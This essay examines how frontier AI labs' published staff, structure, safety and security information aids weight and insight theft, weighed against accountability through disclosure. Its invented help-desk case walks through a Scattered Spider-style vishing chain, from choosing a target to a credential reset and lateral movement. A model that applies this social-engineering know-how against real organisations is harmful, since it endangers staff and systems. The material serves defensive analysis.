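# Organisational transparency and social engineering risk at frontier AI labs

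## What labs reveal about themselves and how attackers use it

Organisational transparency means publishing who works at an organisation, how it is structured and how it handles safety and security. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), all practise it to some degree. They put researchers' names on papers, describe their boards, and publish long documents on the dangers of their models and the precautions they take. Regulators, outside researchers and the public use this material to hold the labs to account.

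Spies and criminals can also read what labs publish about themselves. Social engineering means deceiving or manipulating someone into granting access or revealing information, and it works better when the attacker knows whom to approach and what that person expects to hear. The labs appear to take the threat seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. How much a lab ought to publish therefore depends partly on which published facts help an attacker, and at what point in an attack.

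### What there is to steal

The most obvious target is the model itself. A trained model is a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Sella Nevo, who directs a research centre at the US policy institute RAND, explained the attraction in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Estimates at the time put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million and Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million, whereas running a large language model usually cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or fragments of words). Those models and prices are now out of date, but the large gap between training and running costs is what makes theft attractive.

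Someone who steals a model's weights also escapes the lab's controls. The lab can monitor for misuse only when people use the model through its servers, and a thief can train away the model's refusals. Rodriguez asked whether the next generation of models would soon make the stolen one worthless. Nevo partly agreed about competition between countries but disagreed about misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after the lab has built a better one.

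Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better, held in code, documents and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, reports that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given performance about every eight months. A stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide one finished model. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of tuning a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had stolen this method before publication could have made each of their own models markedly more useful. To profit from an insight, a thief needs chips, data and engineers, or a buyer who has them.

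Insights are hard to guard because some can be explained in a few words. Model weights are large files on servers, whereas an overheard phone call could have revealed the idea for the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models.

Credentials (passwords, access keys, and the codes and devices that confirm a login) are valuable mainly for the access they give, which at a lab can be extensive. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers obtained an API key, a string of characters that lets a program use a model, and used it to access one of the company's most capable models, though not its weights.

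An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it, and a cooperative one can spare an attacker most of the technical work. Nevo gives the example of a lab that lets 50 people read the weights and whose chief executive is 98% confident in each of them. The chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, which leaves nearly a two-in-three chance of a leak. This calculation assumes that the 50 act independently, and it treats doubt about a colleague as a probability of theft, which seems harsh. At 99.9% confidence, the chance of a leak falls to about 5% among 50 people, but it is 63% among 1,000. An attacker looking for the one person in a large group who might cooperate has to find out who belongs to the group, and staff lists are a natural place to start.

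### Ways of working on a person

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, gives several definitions of *social engineering*. Some cover only tricking a person into revealing information, such as a password, while others include unauthorised access and fraud. The broader definitions are more useful because a help-desk worker who resets a login for a stranger may give away the account without revealing any information.

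Most forms of social engineering start with a message or a call. Ordinary phishing sends much the same fraudulent email to many people. IEEE's *Social Engineering (security)* defines spear phishing as a fraudulent message written for a particular person, using facts about them to make it more plausible. Vishing is social engineering by voice call. In both spear phishing and vishing, the attacker usually impersonates a colleague, a technician or an official and invents a story (a pretext) to explain the request. Attackers can easily combine these methods. For example, Reuters' *Chinese Hackers Impersonated Ex-US Official to Steal Emails From AI Experts* (2026) describes hackers who proposed collaborations on AI before steering their targets to websites that stole passwords.

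In elicitation, an attacker steers an innocent-seeming conversation so that the other person gives information away without noticing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that researchers are easy to draw into such conversations because their profession prizes open discussion and because they may not know which technical details count as secret. Attackers can approach them at conferences and at the dinners afterwards.

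An attacker can get an employee's help without deceiving anyone, either by paying for it or by finding someone who already has a grudge or a cause. The attacker can also train an agent and then get them hired at the lab. RAND classes both methods as human intelligence, separate from social engineering. They still belong in this discussion because public information can help with both. An attacker must work out which researcher to bribe, and can read the lab's job adverts before planting an applicant.

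RAND asked 20 specialists in 2025 how such methods compare with an attacker's other options. Workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence as their top concern, and the panel judged social engineering feasible even for one person with limited expertise, several days and $1,000. These findings are informed opinion rather than a count of thefts. One reason for the concern is that these attacks succeed mainly through human and procedural lapses by defenders. Another is that remote workers can't simply ask a colleague across the desk whether they really sent an email.

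### Four kinds of disclosure

What labs publish about themselves concerns their people, their structure, their safety practice or their security practice.

Disclosures about people include staff profiles, author lists and talks. An author list ties a name to a subject, and a talk adds a voice, a date and a city. MITRE's *Gather Victim Org Information* (2020), part of a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, covers how attackers collect such facts. MITRE notes that job roles can show attackers who the key people are and which data they can reach.

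Structure means teams, reporting lines and named officers. Some of this information concerns who controls the company. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public explains how a special share lets the founders largely run the company, and what happens to the powers of its Long-Term Benefit Trust once enough founders leave (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Investors and regulators need to know that. Attackers who deceive staff have more use for everyday facts, such as who approves access requests or which team runs the login system. *Organizational Information*, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's entry in a vocabulary for classifying incidents, lists the organisation chart among the facts that attackers use to pick a victim.

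Labs' disclosures about safety practice include the frameworks they use to decide what precautions a model requires, system cards that report a model's test results, and periodic risk reports. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 disclosed an internal "Model 2", apparently stronger than its best model on offer, and raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). SiliconANGLE reported that staff use Model 2 heavily, including for writing software and generating training data. The disclosure warns the public about risk, but it also tells potential thieves that a more valuable set of weights exists. It does not name the people who guard those weights or describe a way to gain access to them.

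Security practice covers the controls that protect a lab's systems, its suppliers and its past incidents. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections covers both misuse of a model and theft of its weights. Since one document can contain two kinds of disclosure, it makes more sense to sort statements than documents. An earlier Anthropic policy, quoted in the post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, listed the attackers Anthropic meant to stop, from hacktivists to corporate spies, and placed sophisticated or state-compromised insiders out of scope. That was candid, but it also showed any intelligence service where the promised defence ended.

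### From a public fact to access

An invented case shows how differently these disclosures help an attacker. A criminal group wants the code a lab uses to train its models. Its method resembles that of a real criminal group described in *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory from the US agencies FBI and CISA, which they and their foreign partners updated in July 2025.

The group begins by choosing a target. A technical report lists forty authors, and a conference programme shows that one of them will speak about the lab's training infrastructure, which suggests that this person is an engineer with access to the code. At this stage the group relies almost entirely on disclosures about people, and a published team list would supply whatever is still missing. The group may have learned from the lab's risk report that the code was worth having, but not who had it. A general account of security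 controls doesn't help either, unless it mentions which roles have special access.

Next the group needs a contact route, a way to reach someone who can act on the engineer's account. It could write to the engineer at an address printed on a paper, but it chooses the outside firm that runs the lab's IT help desk, a type of supplier the real group also targets. The disclosure that matters at this step is the supplier's name, which is a detail of the lab's security practice. Staff profiles help only if they include contact details. A team chart helps little, and safety documents don't help at all.

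For its pretext, the group will pose as the engineer, locked out of the account while travelling to give the talk. It knows about the trip from the public programme and has a manager's name to mention from a reporting line. Knowing which login product the lab uses would make the caller sound more like an employee, but knowing only that the lab requires two-step login would not. Safety disclosures don't help with this story. They would help if the group were writing to a researcher instead, because a published evaluation gives a stranger something sensible to ask about.

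The fourth step is to obtain the credential. According to the agencies, callers first learn what the help desk requires for a password reset, then gather those details about the chosen employee over further calls, and finally ask the desk to reset the password or transfer the login codes to a device they control. The lab's published information is of limited use here, because the desk itself reveals its procedure and the personal details come from social media, other open sources, commercial tools and leaked databases. The lab's staff page helps only if the desk accepts public information as proof of identity. Team charts and safety documents do not get a caller past an identity check. Disclosing that every reset requires a check in person might send the group elsewhere, while disclosing that the desk resets logins by phone would encourage it. Even phishing-resistant authentication, which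 ties a login cryptographically to the real site so that a fake site cannot capture and reuse it, fails if the desk enrols the caller's device in place of the engineer's.

A group that wanted an employee's help would need other facts, such as the employee's debts, grievances or convictions, and labs publish few of those. But the group might be interested in a policy that excludes sophisticated insiders from its scope.

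Once logged in, the group widens its access. The real intruders search internal document stores for credentials and remote login instructions, approach other employees through internal messaging, and copy source code. They frequently join the calls on which defenders discuss the intrusion. Public material is almost useless to them at this stage. An organisation chart might suggest whom to message next, and a detailed description of how the lab separates its systems might save some exploring, but the intruders can get better information from the internal directory and the network itself. Profiles and safety reports add nothing that they cannot find inside. How far they get depends much more on compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that each person sees only the part their work needs. If the engineer's account opens only a tenth of the training code, the group must start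 again with another employee to get more.

### Which of these facts a lab controls

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is information about a target gathered from public sources. The term covers both a lab's own web pages and its employees' social media, but a lab deciding what to publish needs to distinguish between sources by how much control it has over them. It decides what goes on its own pages. It can ask staff to be discreet about what they post, though this may not work. It cannot control what data brokers sell or retract what has already leaked.

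Attackers draw on all of these. FBI and CISA describe the group searching its victims' websites for work roles and contact information, business-to-business sites for people's positions, and social media for the roles and interests of staff. They say it also uses commercial intelligence tools, leaked databases, and employee logins bought on illicit marketplaces. MITRE's *Gather Victim Identity Information* reports that the same group has taken employees' names from earlier data breaches. Another group has used ZoomInfo, a legitimate seller of business information, to sort possible victims by revenue. The FBI and CISA advisory does not measure how often any one of the sources it lists was decisive.

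MITRE advises organisations to minimise the amount and sensitivity of the information available to outsiders, because attackers gather it beyond the reach of the organisations' defences. This is sensible, but a lab can apply it fully only to its own publications. A disclosure therefore increases risk only to the extent that it adds to what an attacker could find or buy elsewhere. Publishing the name and job title of a well-known researcher, who already has a public profile and a decade of papers, may add almost nothing. But the lab's own page may be the only place to find the name of a help-desk contractor, or of an obscure engineer with unusually wide access.

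## The case for publishing more

The facts that only a lab can supply are useful to its overseers as well as to attackers. Nobody outside a lab can count the people working on a safety problem there or look up which tests a model failed before release. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, based an open letter on this point, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that the companies knew much that the public did not about what their systems could do and how well their protections worked. They added that the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments, none to share it with civil society, and "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

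Those obligations have grown since. California's SB 53 makes the largest AI companies publish their safety protocols. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, Senator Scott Wiener contrasted his bill with the EU's AI Act, under which companies give their safety plans privately to a government agency. SB 53 requires less detail, but companies must publish it "to ensure greater accountability". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who endorsed both the letter and the bill, complained that "we have fewer legal requirements on these companies than we do on sandwich shops". Jessica Newman, who studies AI risk management at Berkeley, expected the law to produce public information that "helps surface signs of threats in a timely manner". That is why supporters want publication as well as a private report to an agency. A researcher or journalist may catch something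 that a regulator misses.

### What outsiders can do with it

Naming the person in charge of safety at a lab gives outsiders someone to question and lets them notice when that person leaves. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's head of safety left in July 2026 as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president. Because the post was public, anyone could ask who would fill it. This is a reason to name a few people at the top of the company, but it gives almost no support for naming all forty authors on a technical report.

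Team sizes and reporting lines show whether a lab has assigned staff to carry out its commitments, and published governance terms let outsiders check whether the body with the power to intervene uses it. Not For Private Gain (2026), an outside group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, compared the conduct of the company's nonprofit with the agreements that set out its role. The group saw "warning signs" that the nonprofit might not be overseeing the business as independently as the agreements intended. OpenAI may have a good explanation, but the group could not have made this comparison without access to the agreements.

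Safety frameworks work the same way, because a lab that publishes its commitments can be caught breaking them. The post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* compared the company's defences with its own published policy. Other outsiders grade several labs at once. Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, according to *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026). Anthropic led in five of the six domains, but the panel still singled it out for "questionable military engagements". One problem with grading from public material is that a lab that reports an embarrassing test result gives graders more to criticise than a lab that never ran the test.

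### The Superalignment team

*Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, July 2023) is the best-known example. It announced a team that would work out how to make AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. OpenAI set a four-year deadline for solving the core technical problems and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Publishing these details told outsiders who was responsible and gave them a deadline and an amount of compute to hold the company to.

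The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) then cited half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that it never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, including requests for spare capacity between the quarterly budgets. Most said that the difficulty getting compute worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, while one said that it had been a problem from the start.

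OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, but Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike publicly. They thanked him, agreed that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match each new model, and described an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones.

Without the 2023 announcement, OpenAI could have closed the team quietly. Because the company had presented Sutskever and Leike as the leaders of a programme, their resignations immediately raised a question about the programme. And because it had publicly promised the team computing power, giving the team only a fraction of that was more than an internal grievance. It was evidence about whether to believe OpenAI's next promise.

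Outsiders learned of the shortfall from Leike and from people who spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares, not from the announcement. They can't count on such disclosures. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information, a reason the researchers dispute. ABC News reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

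The pledge was also too vague to check. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team whether it meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or a percent or two at first and the bulk in the fourth year. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little compute for ten months and still been on schedule. The company didn't clearly promise the compute to this team either. In its announcement, it dedicated the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment and then said that many teams should contribute, so it could have counted work done elsewhere. The lesson for advocates of openness is to ask for a pledge that sets a share for each year, defines what counts, and includes an annual figure for what the team received.

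None of this would have helped a thief much. Sutskever and Leike were already prominent, and a thief could not work out from a percentage how many chips a lab owns or how to log in to them. Outsiders followed the whole affair without a list of the other 25 people.

### Two more reorganisations

OpenAI has since reorganised other safety work, and outsiders have had less information about it. In February 2026, Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams. Because Altman had publicly announced the team's leader in September 2024, readers could at least tell what had ended and how long it had lasted.

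OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its story. A spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, whom it named.

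Constantin points out that both sides agreed that separate senior people were responsible for separate risks, but disagreed about whether this still amounted to a team. She also notes that OpenAI had not previously named the executive to whom this work reported. It took a damaging story for OpenAI to do so, more than five weeks after the last head of safety's departure was first reported. Nobody disputed in 2024 that Superalignment was gone, but in 2026 readers had to choose between a newspaper's sources and a spokesperson. A one-page chart of the safety teams before and after July would have settled most of the argument.

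### How much companies disclose

Few companies publish such a chart. The evidence comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which each year scores the companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the third edition, uses 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model (data, computing power, staff), 30 the model and its risks, and 36 its use and the company's accountability.

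The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven companies reported on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

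| Company | Score out of 100 | Discloses organisation chart | Reports risk tests at release | Names outside risk evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writer | 72 | Yes | No | No |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | 46 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 41 | No | No | No |
| Amazon | 39 | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | 35 | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 32 | No | No | No |
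| Meta | 31 | No | No | No |
| Alibaba | 26 | No | No | No |
| Mistral | 18 | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | 14 | No | No | No |
| xAI | 14 | No | No | No |

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) reports an average company score of about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers changed the test. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and many of the rest became stricter. Companies also cooperated less, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to write a report, compared with 74% the year before. That alone would lower the average, because a company that writes its own report can reveal things that no outsider could find.

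Cases where a company discloses less than it did before are better evidence that companies have become more secretive. OpenAI disclosed in 2024 that it trained on Microsoft's cloud, but in 2025 it named no cloud provider. Its account of how it enforces its rules for users also shrank from a full paragraph to little more than a remark that the model can refuse some requests. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven scored lower in 2025, while IBM and Writer rose sharply. Stanford HAI concluded in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* that a company's openness depends mostly on how much it chooses to prioritise openness, rather than on industry-wide incentives.

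IBM's score of 95 is weak evidence that the others could publish far more without much added risk. IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million, far below the estimate for GPT-4 years earlier, so a thief would have less reason to want it. The three companies that disclose an organisation chart all sell mainly to other businesses, and none competes at the frontier, so their experience is a poor guide to the risk that publishing one would pose for Anthropic or OpenAI.

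Twelve of the thirteen companies publish tests of what their models can do, but only four test for risks before release and publish the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability scores help to sell a model, whereas risk results might help someone to sue. Seven companies say what level of risk they would consider unacceptable. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI publish evidence on whether their safeguards work, so readers can often learn that a safeguard exists but not whether it is effective.

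Eight of the thirteen companies describe their measures against theft of model weights, which is more openness than one might expect. Wan and colleagues acknowledge the worry that such descriptions weaken the defences, but believe that companies can meet their standard "with minimal, if any, loss to security". They note that Anthropic and Google both meet it, although each cites security when withholding other things. So two likely targets consider a general description safe to publish. Nobody tested this against an attacker, however, and Google declines to state how much computing power it uses, partly because exact figures, put together, could help "bad actors triangulate even more specifics of our approach".

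### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long argued against relying on secrecy of this kind. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of requirements for military ciphers. One was that a system must not depend on the secrecy of its design, so that an army loses nothing if the enemy captures it. Only the key should need to be secret. A modern cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys, and an attacker who has read the complete design still has to find the right one. If a key leaks, its owner can replace it in moments, whereas replacing a leaked design may take years.

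The principle implies that a lab's defences should hold against someone who knows the organisation chart, the login product and the help desk's procedure. Only the credentials need to stay secret. If publishing a reporting line would let a stranger in, the fault lies with the check that accepted knowledge of it as proof of identity, and hiding the chart only delays an attack.

The obvious reply is that people, unlike ciphers, can be deceived by a plausible story. Every wrong key to a cipher fails equally, and knowing the designer's name does not help anyone break it. Suppose that a help desk resets an employee's account for one in 200 callers who know only the employee's name, and for one in 20 who also know the manager's name and the employee's travel plans. The extra facts make a caller ten times as likely to succeed, though none of them is secret. The lab also cannot replace its staff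 when these facts get out, as it could replace a leaked key.

An advocate can answer that the lab should change how its help desk works. If every reset requires a check in person, the desk, like a good cipher, can stay secure even when a caller knows about managers and travel plans. This seems right for logins and resets, where a lab can replace a judgement about a stranger with a test that the stranger can't talk their way through. It doesn't work for bribery or for a conversation with a researcher at a conference dinner, where there is no such test. In those cases, knowing whom to approach is a real advantage, and withholding that information can at least slow an attacker down.

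Kerckhoffs's principle also does not show that labs should publish more. It requires a system to stay secure if exposed, but does not require its owner to expose it. A lab could build defences that would withstand full publicity and still keep its organisation chart private. The reason to publish has to come from accountability, and following the principle only lowers the expected harm of doing so.

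### What advocates concede

None of these advocates asks labs to publish everything. Hilton and colleagues accept that companies may protect trade secrets, and that employees who raise a concern should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They would have employees use an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body before going public, if an adequate one exists. Wiener describes disclosures "in redacted form to protect intellectual property". Wan and colleagues write of "complex tradeoffs" over security. Their indicator on organisation charts covers how a company organises the employees who build and release a model, which the company can describe by team without naming anyone below the leaders.

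These concessions keep private much of the information that the hypothetical criminal group in the previous section needed. Outsiders can hold a lab to its commitments without knowing which firm runs its help desk, who has access to the training code or when an engineer is travelling. It is harder to decide whether to publish reporting lines, because journalists use them to find out who is responsible for safety and callers use them to pose as colleagues. Journalists have a strong need to know who holds the senior positions, and those names are mostly public already. The name of a manager two or three levels down still helps a caller, and advocates have not yet explained how the public would use it.

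## The case for revealing less

People who want labs to reveal less worry about facts as small as that manager's name. They argue that, besides criminals, labs now face foreign intelligence services, which have the staff and patience to collect such facts for years. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) said it was working with the labs against foreign intelligence threats that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people", as Lotz reported in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (2026).

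### The argument from espionage

The best-known version of this argument is *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, expected AI to become decisive in military competition and intelligence services to spend whatever it took to steal it. He argued that labs had to secure their algorithmic secrets years before they had to secure weights to the same standard. He thought stealing GPT-4 would not help China much, but the labs were already working out the methods behind far stronger models.

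Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Stealing two years of secrets would then be equivalent to having a cluster of chips about ten times as large, and stealing four years of secrets to having one about a hundred times as large. He guessed that US export controls raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold, so a leak of one year's progress would cancel the controls' effect. These figures are upper bounds, because they assume that the thief can use every secret as well as the lab that discovered it.

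He thought labs protected these secrets about as well as a random startup would. Thousands of people had access to them, and a spy could pick them up at a San Francisco party or by looking through an office window. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, heard similar stories from lab insiders, according to The Washington Times (2024). In one, a lab's security official told a colleague that the lab was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled its work. Gladstone's investigators were baffled that anyone expected thieves to display what they had stolen. The story reached them second-hand, but their objection is sound, because seeing no sign of theft is weak evidence that none occurred.

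Aschenbrenner thought labs could keep their secrets because only dozens of people at a lab need the key details of a given breakthrough. Trading firms such as Jane Street keep theirs, even though an employee could give away the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation. Some people object that strict security would slow research. He replied that a 10% slowdown might hurt one lab competing with others, but American labs as a group would do better to work at 90% speed and keep their lead than to lose all of it. That comparison is lopsided because it sets a modest slowdown against the instant theft of everything. He may still be right that labs spend too little on security, because each lab pays for its own precautions while the whole country benefits.

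Most of his proposals, such as vetting, monitoring and dividing up information, limit what employees can see and do, so a lab could adopt them all and still publish its staff list. The argument for hiding the list comes mainly from operations security.

### Operations security

Operations security (OPSEC) means finding and limiting harmless-looking facts that help an adversary when combined. NIST's glossary entry *operations security (OPSEC)* lists five steps: identifying critical information, analysing threats, analysing vulnerabilities, assessing risks and applying countermeasures.

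Suppose a profile on a lab's website describes an engineer as working on training infrastructure. The lab first decides what it must keep from an adversary, in this case the identity of the people who can open the training code. It then asks who would want this information and could act on it, such as a criminal group seeking a login or an intelligence service seeking a recruit. Next, it looks for the weakness that the profile exposes, such as a help desk that resets accounts for anyone who sounds like the engineer. It can assess the risk with a formula from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Understanding OPSEC* (2023): risk = threat × vulnerability × impact. Finally, it chooses a countermeasure that reduces at least one of those factors.

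Because the formula multiplies its factors, the lab can work on whichever is easiest to reduce. In the earlier help-desk example, hiding the manager's name and the employee's travel plans would cut a caller's chance of success tenfold, from one in 20 to one in 200. An in-person check that only one impostor in 10,000 could pass would cut it 500-fold, and would still work after the facts leaked. In its example of a firm with poorly protected personal records, the NCSC suggests encryption, stronger logins and staff training. OPSEC therefore supports secrecy only where secrecy is the best countermeasure available. That is most plausible for bribery and elicitation, where the lab has no identity check to strengthen.

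The timing of a disclosure also matters. A military definition that NIST reproduces covers what an adversary could piece together "in time to be useful". A lab that waits until after a researcher's talk to publicise it loses little and avoids telling impostors about a trip they could use as an excuse when they call, although the conference will probably publish its own programme beforehand.

### How harmless facts combine

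OPSEC is based on the mosaic theory. David Pozen's *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005) defines this as the idea that items of information of little or no use alone can gain significance in combination. The FBI once ran a test called Operation Mosaic on seemingly innocuous information released under the Freedom of Information Act. The FBI's director described the test in a 1982 article, which Senior Circuit Judge Williams later recounted.

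Suppose a lab employs 2,000 people, and a paper lists 40 of them as authors. Staff profiles show that five of the 40 work on training infrastructure. According to a job advertisement, the team with access to the training code is in London, and only one of the five lives there. No single document identifies this person, but together they reduce 2,000 candidates to one. Without the advertisement, an attacker would still have only five people to try. Withholding one piece may therefore achieve little, so a cautious lab is tempted to withhold them all.

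Governments already ask staff to trim their profiles. In 2022 the British Ministry of Defence told its workforce to delete details of their security clearances from LinkedIn, according to Fortune's *Federal workers advertising top secret national security clearances on LinkedIn* (2022). On June 3, 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a bulletin about China's use of professional networking sites. AEI's *China's LinkedIn Espionage Is Only Getting More Advanced* (2026) calls the bulletin unprecedented. According to Bitdefender, the agencies warned that people without a clearance can be useful to spies too, and that even a CV has intelligence value because it lists past employers, specialist knowledge and contacts. A lab researcher's profile often contains the same things. But the bulletin describes payments of a few hundred to several thousand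 dollars per report, with more for sensitive material, according to TechRepublic's *Chinese Spies Using LinkedIn, Job Sites to Recruit Western Workers*. The lower sums would be unlikely to tempt a well-paid AI researcher.

Comparing a paper's author list with earlier ones shows who has joined a project and who has stopped publishing. Omissions can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals, and concluded that the work had become secret. A lab that suddenly removes the names from one kind of paper may similarly draw attention to that work.

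Job advertisements can reveal a lab's defences. OpenAI recently sought a senior security investigator with a US security clearance, at least eight years' experience and skill with several kinds of monitoring tool, according to *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. One kind of tool detects unusual behaviour by employees, and another detects sensitive data leaving the company. A spy could infer that an employee they recruit should avoid sudden changes of habit, though any competent spy would already assume that.

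As with author lists, outsiders can learn more by comparing job advertisements over time. In early 2024 OpenAI was looking for an insider-risk investigator with only three years' experience. Huxiu also cites counts by Revelio Labs, a recruitment-data company that has in effect tracked the growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences against spies. The counts show OpenAI's recruitment for such roles rising from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026, and Anthropic's from nine in 2024 to 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026.

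The mosaic theory can justify withholding almost anything. Pozen considers it "essentially valid", but found that US agencies had applied it in ways that were "unfalsifiable" and open to abuse, and he wanted courts to examine such claims more closely. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, similarly distinguishes the theory as a fact about the world, which is uncontroversial, from its use as an argument. A lab that relies on the theory ought to explain which other facts an attacker could combine with the withheld one, and what the attacker could then do. Google makes a mosaic argument when it worries that exact computing figures would help outsiders work out its methods, but it identifies only the secret at risk, not the other facts outsiders would combine with those figures.

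### Agencies that may hide their staff

US law already lets some government agencies withhold information about their organisation and staff. Section 6 of the CIA Act of 1949 exempts the agency from any law that requires it to publish its organisation or functions, or the names, official titles, salaries or number of its employees. The National Security Agency Act of 1959 gives the NSA much the same protection and also covers information about its activities. A narrower provision from 1999, section 130b of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, lets the Secretary of Defense withhold the names, ranks, duty addresses, titles and pay of people in overseas, sensitive or routinely deployable units. Units that handle classified information count as sensitive.

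Advocates of restriction can fairly say that Congress saw a danger in disclosing exactly the facts that a lab's team page contains. Congress also did not require the CIA or the NSA to show that publishing any particular name would cause harm.

The comparison is much weaker on oversight, because elected representatives still receive information about these agencies that the public does not. The U.S. Code requires the President to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and section 130b does not authorize officials to withhold information from Congress.

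Congress granted the CIA its secrecy and can take it away, whereas a private lab decides for itself what to reveal. Few laws require a lab to publish names or an organisation chart, so it needs no exemption to withhold them. No legislative committee has as much right to know what a lab is doing as Congress has with the CIA.

Aschenbrenner would accept a larger role for government. He argued that only a government could protect labs from the most capable states, since it can vet staff intensively and threaten leakers with prison. In Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026), Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said that some labs may not want the governance that traditional defence companies face. Intelligence agencies are subject to oversight as well as being secretive, so a lab that claims the same secrecy without accepting similar oversight is not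 fully following their precedent.

### What labs restrict now

Labs have tightened their internal security since Aschenbrenner wrote. By July 2025, OpenAI required fingerprint scans in some office areas and kept its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. Employees could work only on projects they were cleared for, a practice that The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* calls "information tenting". While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access.

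OpenAI now has "tented spaces" and turnstiles, according to a Financial Times report that Constantin summarises. An FBI veteran of nearly 24 years runs its corporate security. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) reported that the company also trains staff to recognise honeypots, in which a spy uses a romantic or sexual relationship to obtain secrets. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has hired people from US intelligence agencies into "internal risk" jobs to look for threats among its own employees. Its national security advisory council includes a former senator and a former deputy director of the CIA.

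These measures mostly limit what people inside a lab can see, so a lab can adopt them and still be quite open with the public. For example, it can divide its code among teams and still publish who leads each one.

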